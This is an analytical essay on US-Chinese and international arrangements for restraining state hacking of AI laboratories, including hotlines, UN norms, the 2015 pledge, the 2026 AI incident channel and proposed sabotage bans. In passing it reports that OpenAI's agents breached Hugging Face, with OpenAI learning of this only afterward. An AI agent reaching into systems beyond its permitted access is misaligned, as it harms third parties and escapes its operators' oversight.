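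Cold War experience offers some reassurance that a government can accept one kind of surveillance without accepting every kind. The Soviet Union tolerated satellites for decades while still arresting American spies. This distinction lasted partly because satellites and spies worked so differently. A clause that protected specific methods, such as photography from orbit, would be much easier to apply than one that protected any activity meant for verification, because a thief could claim to be verifying but could not steal a model by taking photographs from orbit. The two governments could also test indoor monitoring at a data center that held no secret models, where a failure would reveal little.

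## Agreements to restrain hacking, and proposals for AI facilities

A treaty could protect the satellites that photograph AI data centers and still leave governments free to hack the laboratories that use those data centers. Stopping the hacking would take a separate agreement. The main promises states have made about their own hacking since 2013 are all voluntary, and states have broken some of them.

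### Hotlines and voluntary norms

In June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up several communication links between their governments for crises caused by hacking. One was a secure telephone line between the White House and Russia's Security Council. Another used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had set up in the 1980s to exchange notices about missiles. On October 31, 2016, the Obama administration used the nuclear centers' link to warn Russia against interfering in the coming election. The message got through, but Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails months earlier, which Russia denied, and it is unclear what, if anything, the warning prevented.

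A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk that states will misread each other without limiting their weapons. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose 57 members include the United States and Russia but not China, adopted its first such measures for cyberspace in 2013 and had 16 by 2016. Members name contact officials, explain their policies and may ask for consultations after an incident. The United Nations opened a worldwide directory of contacts in 2024, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer.

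The United Nations has also tried to put some targets off limits. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under one of them, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, in violation of international law. The General Assembly endorsed the norms that December. That month, hackers whom the United States later linked to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine.

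A new group of experts failed to agree in 2017, but two UN groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021. In July 2025, member states agreed to replace these temporary groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, starting in 2026. Diplomats can regularly raise complaints there, but the forum has no power to investigate an intrusion.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial theft

In September 2015, after American officials had threatened sanctions, Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, but they did not promise to stop spying for national security. Three months earlier, the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, had named China as the leading suspect in the theft of government personnel records and said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." American officials objected to the theft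 of business secrets but treated the personnel records as a legitimate target for spying.

The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were Chinese or worked for Chinese interests. The network break-ins it detected fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

FireEye attributed the decline partly to American pressure, such as the 2014 indictment of five Chinese military officers, and to Xi's reorganization of the armed forces. Xi's campaign against corruption would also have discouraged officers from hacking for private profit. But the hackers may also have become harder to catch as work moved from the army to the more skilled Ministry of State Security. If FireEye had detected 60% of intrusions in 2013 and 20% in 2016, the real number would have fallen only by half, from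 100 a month to 50.

The restraint did not last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, the United States charged two men it linked to the Ministry of State Security with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. A trade war had begun by then, so China may have thought it had less to lose. The pledge probably helped for a while, but the timing suggests that it confirmed a decline in hacking that had other causes.

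The pledge would be hard to apply to AI because it depends on the thief's purpose. A Chinese intelligence service that stole a training method would break the pledge if it gave the method to DeepSeek, but not if it gave it to the military, and American investigators might never learn who had received it.

### Whether AI laboratories count as critical infrastructure

The UN experts left each state to decide which infrastructure is critical. Britain added data centers to its list in September 2024. The American list, which the White House reaffirmed that year, has 16 sectors, including information technology, communications and energy, but no separate one for AI developers. An American official could argue that a large data center belongs to one of these sectors. China's rules are also broad enough to include facilities whose failure would endanger national security.

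Even a formal designation would leave a gap, because the norm concerns services to the public. A data center that runs a model for hospitals provides such a service, but one that is training an unreleased model doesn't yet serve anybody outside the company, so a saboteur's government could argue that the norm did not apply.

The norm also covers damage but not espionage. A foothold like those Volt Typhoon left in American utilities does not clearly violate it until someone uses the foothold to cause damage, and by then it is too late for the norm to prevent a misreading of the intruder's intent.

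### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, since Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

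In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. A threat from third parties was easier to discuss than what the two governments do to each other.

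Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the American side. According to i-Media, the planned agenda included cyberattacks directed by AI, which are a different subject from cyberattacks on AI laboratories. China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the first dialogue had taken place as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On September 20, Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026).

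During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House used Trump's term "Super Intelligence" for both, while the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) used "AI". The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government's announcement of the AI dialogue and channel mentions intrusions into AI laboratories.

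It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

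Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they met amid friction over American chip restrictions and a scandal at Nvidia involving an alleged Chinese spy.

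Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can set thresholds and follow up. This matters particularly for hacking, because treasury and commerce officials may not know about an operation that the NSA or the Ministry of State Security is running.

| Arrangement | What it restrains or provides | Whether it covers an intruder who only watches an AI laboratory |
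|---|---|---|
| US-Russian links, 2013 | A way to ask about an incident | Either government could ask |
| UN norm, 2015 | Intentional damage to critical infrastructure | No |
| US-Chinese pledge, 2015 | Theft of business secrets to help companies | Only if companies benefit |
| US-Chinese AI channel, 2026 | Warnings about AI incidents, which neither government has defined | Unclear |

The new channel is better suited to an accident like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. In the earlier calculation for rival states, claiming an accident after the victim had found the intruder raised the probability that the intrusion was accidental only from 5% to 14%.

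A warning before the discovery would be much more convincing, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would rarely expose it. Suppose that a government would send such a warning in 50% of accidents and 1% of ordered operations:

P(accident | early warning) = (0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 72%

OpenAI, however, learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face announced the breach, so it could not have used a channel to give an earlier warning.

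### Putting training systems off limits to sabotage

The two governments could promise not to damage or corrupt each other's AI training systems. The UN norms set a precedent by asking states not to harm the emergency teams that respond to hacking. The promise would address the central misreading, in which a victim mistakes espionage for preparation for sabotage. A victim who trusted the promise could treat a foothold as espionage, evict the intruder and complain.

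The promise wouldn't have to be fully convincing. In the earlier calculation, ten of every 100 intruders were preparing an attack, and officials who put the harm from an attack at 100 responded if that share exceeded 9%. Those officials would wait if they thought the promise had persuaded more than one of the ten to stay out. Officials who put the harm at 500 would wait only if they thought it had persuaded more than eight.

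If a government broke a promise not to sabotage rival AI projects, the result would usually look like a training run that went wrong, which also happens without sabotage. A government that was losing the race and expected to lose permanently would have the most to gain from cheating. It could sign the promise, keep its footholds in rival networks and break the promise once. The promise would also contradict MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage, so a government could not credibly adopt both.

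### A hotline for intrusions, and one call on it

Suppose Washington and Beijing had a hotline for discussing intrusions at AI laboratories, and the company in the hypothetical case had just found the contractor's account. Its engineers would first save a protected copy of the half-trained model, and the company would then tell the government.

On the second day, American officials send a message saying they have found unauthorized access to an AI company's training systems and asking that any Chinese access end within 48 hours. They add that they will regard any change to the training run as sabotage. They don't name the account or explain how they found it. The Chinese duty officer replies that China opposes all hacking and will look into the matter.

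On the fourth day, the hidden program deletes itself and activity on the account stops, though Beijing has admitted nothing. Suppose that 70% of foreign services that were only watching would leave after such a message, compared with 40% of those preparing an attack. If the officials initially put the probability of attack preparation at 10%, the departure lowers it to 6%, and they can wait even if they put the harm from an attack at 100. If the intruder had stayed, the probability would have risen to 18%, and they would have responded.

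The exchange could fail at any stage. A company that feared for its share price might never report the intrusion, and OpenAI did not report the one it suffered in 2023. If the message is vague, Beijing may not know which of its operations the Americans have found, but if it is precise, the intruders learn how they were detected. The duty officer may have no authority to question the Ministry of State Security, or may not answer the call. China's defense ministry refused a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

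The intruder may also be Russian. China would then have nothing to withdraw, and the Americans might mistake its honest denial for defiance, particularly if the Russians had planted evidence implicating China. Or the intruder may be a saboteur, who would have 48 hours to act. The intruder might also only pretend to leave and keep a second foothold. If 70% of saboteurs did this, investigators would learn nothing from a departure, and the probability that the intruder was a saboteur would remain at 10%.

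Victims could cheat as well. A government could report an intrusion it had not found, then watch which accounts stopped being used. After a few false reports, neither side would believe a real one.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Regular talks would at least show each side how quickly the other answers and whether the other's officials can find out what their own hackers are doing. The two governments could begin by discussing intrusions by criminals, whom neither has a reason to protect.

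### Advance notice of large training runs

A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Similar notice of large AI training runs would help keep analysts from mistaking a jump in a data center's power use for a rival's secret bid for superintelligence. It might also remove one reason to hack into a rival's laboratories, because a government that knew when a run had started would have less need to watch for one.

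The European Union already requires something similar from companies. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed a set amount of computation. An American-Chinese version could use a comparable threshold.

A breach of such an agreement would be hard to spot, because satellites can't show what a data center's chips are doing. The leading country would gain by hiding a training run, while a country that was behind might announce runs it could not carry out in order to look stronger.

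The worst drawback is that announcing a training run's start date would help a saboteur plan. The run would be exposed to sabotage for months, whereas a missile is in flight for only about half an hour. Governments could reduce this risk by announcing only the run's approximate size and the quarter in which it would begin, but that would reassure a nervous rival less.

### Letting intruders read but not write

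A different kind of rule would tolerate espionage but limit what spies could do. Intruders could copy records but not hold any permission that would let them stop a run or alter data. This would prevent the misreading at the center of the cybersecurity dilemma, because an intruder without those permissions would look different from a saboteur.

Intruders rarely enter a system without changing it. They install hidden programs, create accounts and delete logs to hide their activity. The group that Google found in medical research institutions added a rule to the victim's email system to steal messages. A strict ban on changes would therefore outlaw most espionage, and a looser one would need a list of permitted changes, which would show defenders where to look.

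A breach would be easier to recognize than a breach of a promise not to sabotage, because investigators could check the permissions of any account they found. The country with weaker models would gain even without cheating, because read access would let it copy the other country's model weights.

No American president is likely to sign a document that permits Chinese spies to read OpenAI's files, so the rule could work only if it were unspoken. Intelligence services on both sides would have to notice that intruders who only read files met a milder response, which would take years and many discovered intrusions. Each government would also have to know what its own hackers and contractors were doing.

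### Unilateral signals of restraint

Even without an agreement, a country can try to reduce its rival's fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it would not "trample" another country, meaning use powerful AI to threaten that country's survival. Their proposal is not a limit on hacking, but a rival that didn't expect to be trampled would have less reason to sabotage an American laboratory. Any intruder it sent would therefore be more likely to be there only to observe.

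They describe two ways to make the promise believable. One is a costly signal, such as a public commitment that would damage the country's reputation if broken. The other is a "foreclosure guarantee," a step that would make trampling very difficult or impossible even if a later government wanted it.

Costly signals face two problems. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that deters a country today may mean little once AI has made it far more powerful. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to ignore the penalty. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions change as new leaders take office, and existing leaders may want more as more becomes possible.

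In 2018, Trump relaxed Obama's limits on American hacking. A Chinese official who had correctly judged Obama to be cautious would have been wrong to expect the United States to remain so under his successor.

Patell and Guest accept that reassuring a rival is hard if it is certain that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage. They think reassurance is more feasible when the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. Reassurance would then only have to reduce the rival's fear enough to make preventive war look like the worse choice. That standard is sensible, but the rival would see a broken assurance only after the United States had become powerful enough to trample it.

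A promise not to hack would be harder to check than some other unilateral promises. In April 2022, the United States said it would stop testing missiles that destroy satellites. Other countries can tell whether it has kept its word, because anyone with a good telescope or radar can see the debris from such a test. They would have no such evidence to check a promise not to hack foreign AI laboratories.

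A promise to restrain hacking that covered only the US government might not reassure officials who see private laboratories as part of it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as evidence of American state power.

### Whether anyone can verify restraint in secret operations

Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School made the skeptics' case in a 2011 essay, *Cybersecurity Treaties*. He argued that governments could not verify limits on one another's hacking, and that the United States would have to give up too much of its own hacking to get anything in return. Inspectors can't count copies of a program the way they count missile launchers. A government that finds no intruders does not know whether its rival has kept the agreement or learned to hide better. FireEye's figures left the same doubt after 2015.

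The political scientist Joseph Nye has suggested restricting targets instead of weapons, which would avoid part of this problem. Neither side would have to inspect the other's code. The victim would check its own networks and, if it found an intrusion, could cite the rule in the agreement.

This kind of checking works better against many footholds than against one. If defenders have a 30% chance each year of finding any given foothold and tracing it to the right country, a government that kept ten would have a 97% chance of being caught at least once within a year. With only one, it would have a 70% chance of not being caught, and one may be enough to ruin a training run.

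Good backups would make that remaining foothold less dangerous, and they don't depend on the rival's honesty. An agreement would also be easier to accept if a single violation could not decide the race.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition, and the 2015 pledge offers some support for this view. In that pledge, China accepted for the first time a distinction between stealing trade secrets and ordinary espionage. The theft continued, but American prosecutors could later accuse China of breaking its promise. A similar distinction between watching a training run and sabotaging it would be worth having even if both governments expected some cheating. They would have to agree on it before anyone discovered a foothold in a lab's network, because afterward each would suspect the other of drawing the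 line to suit its case.
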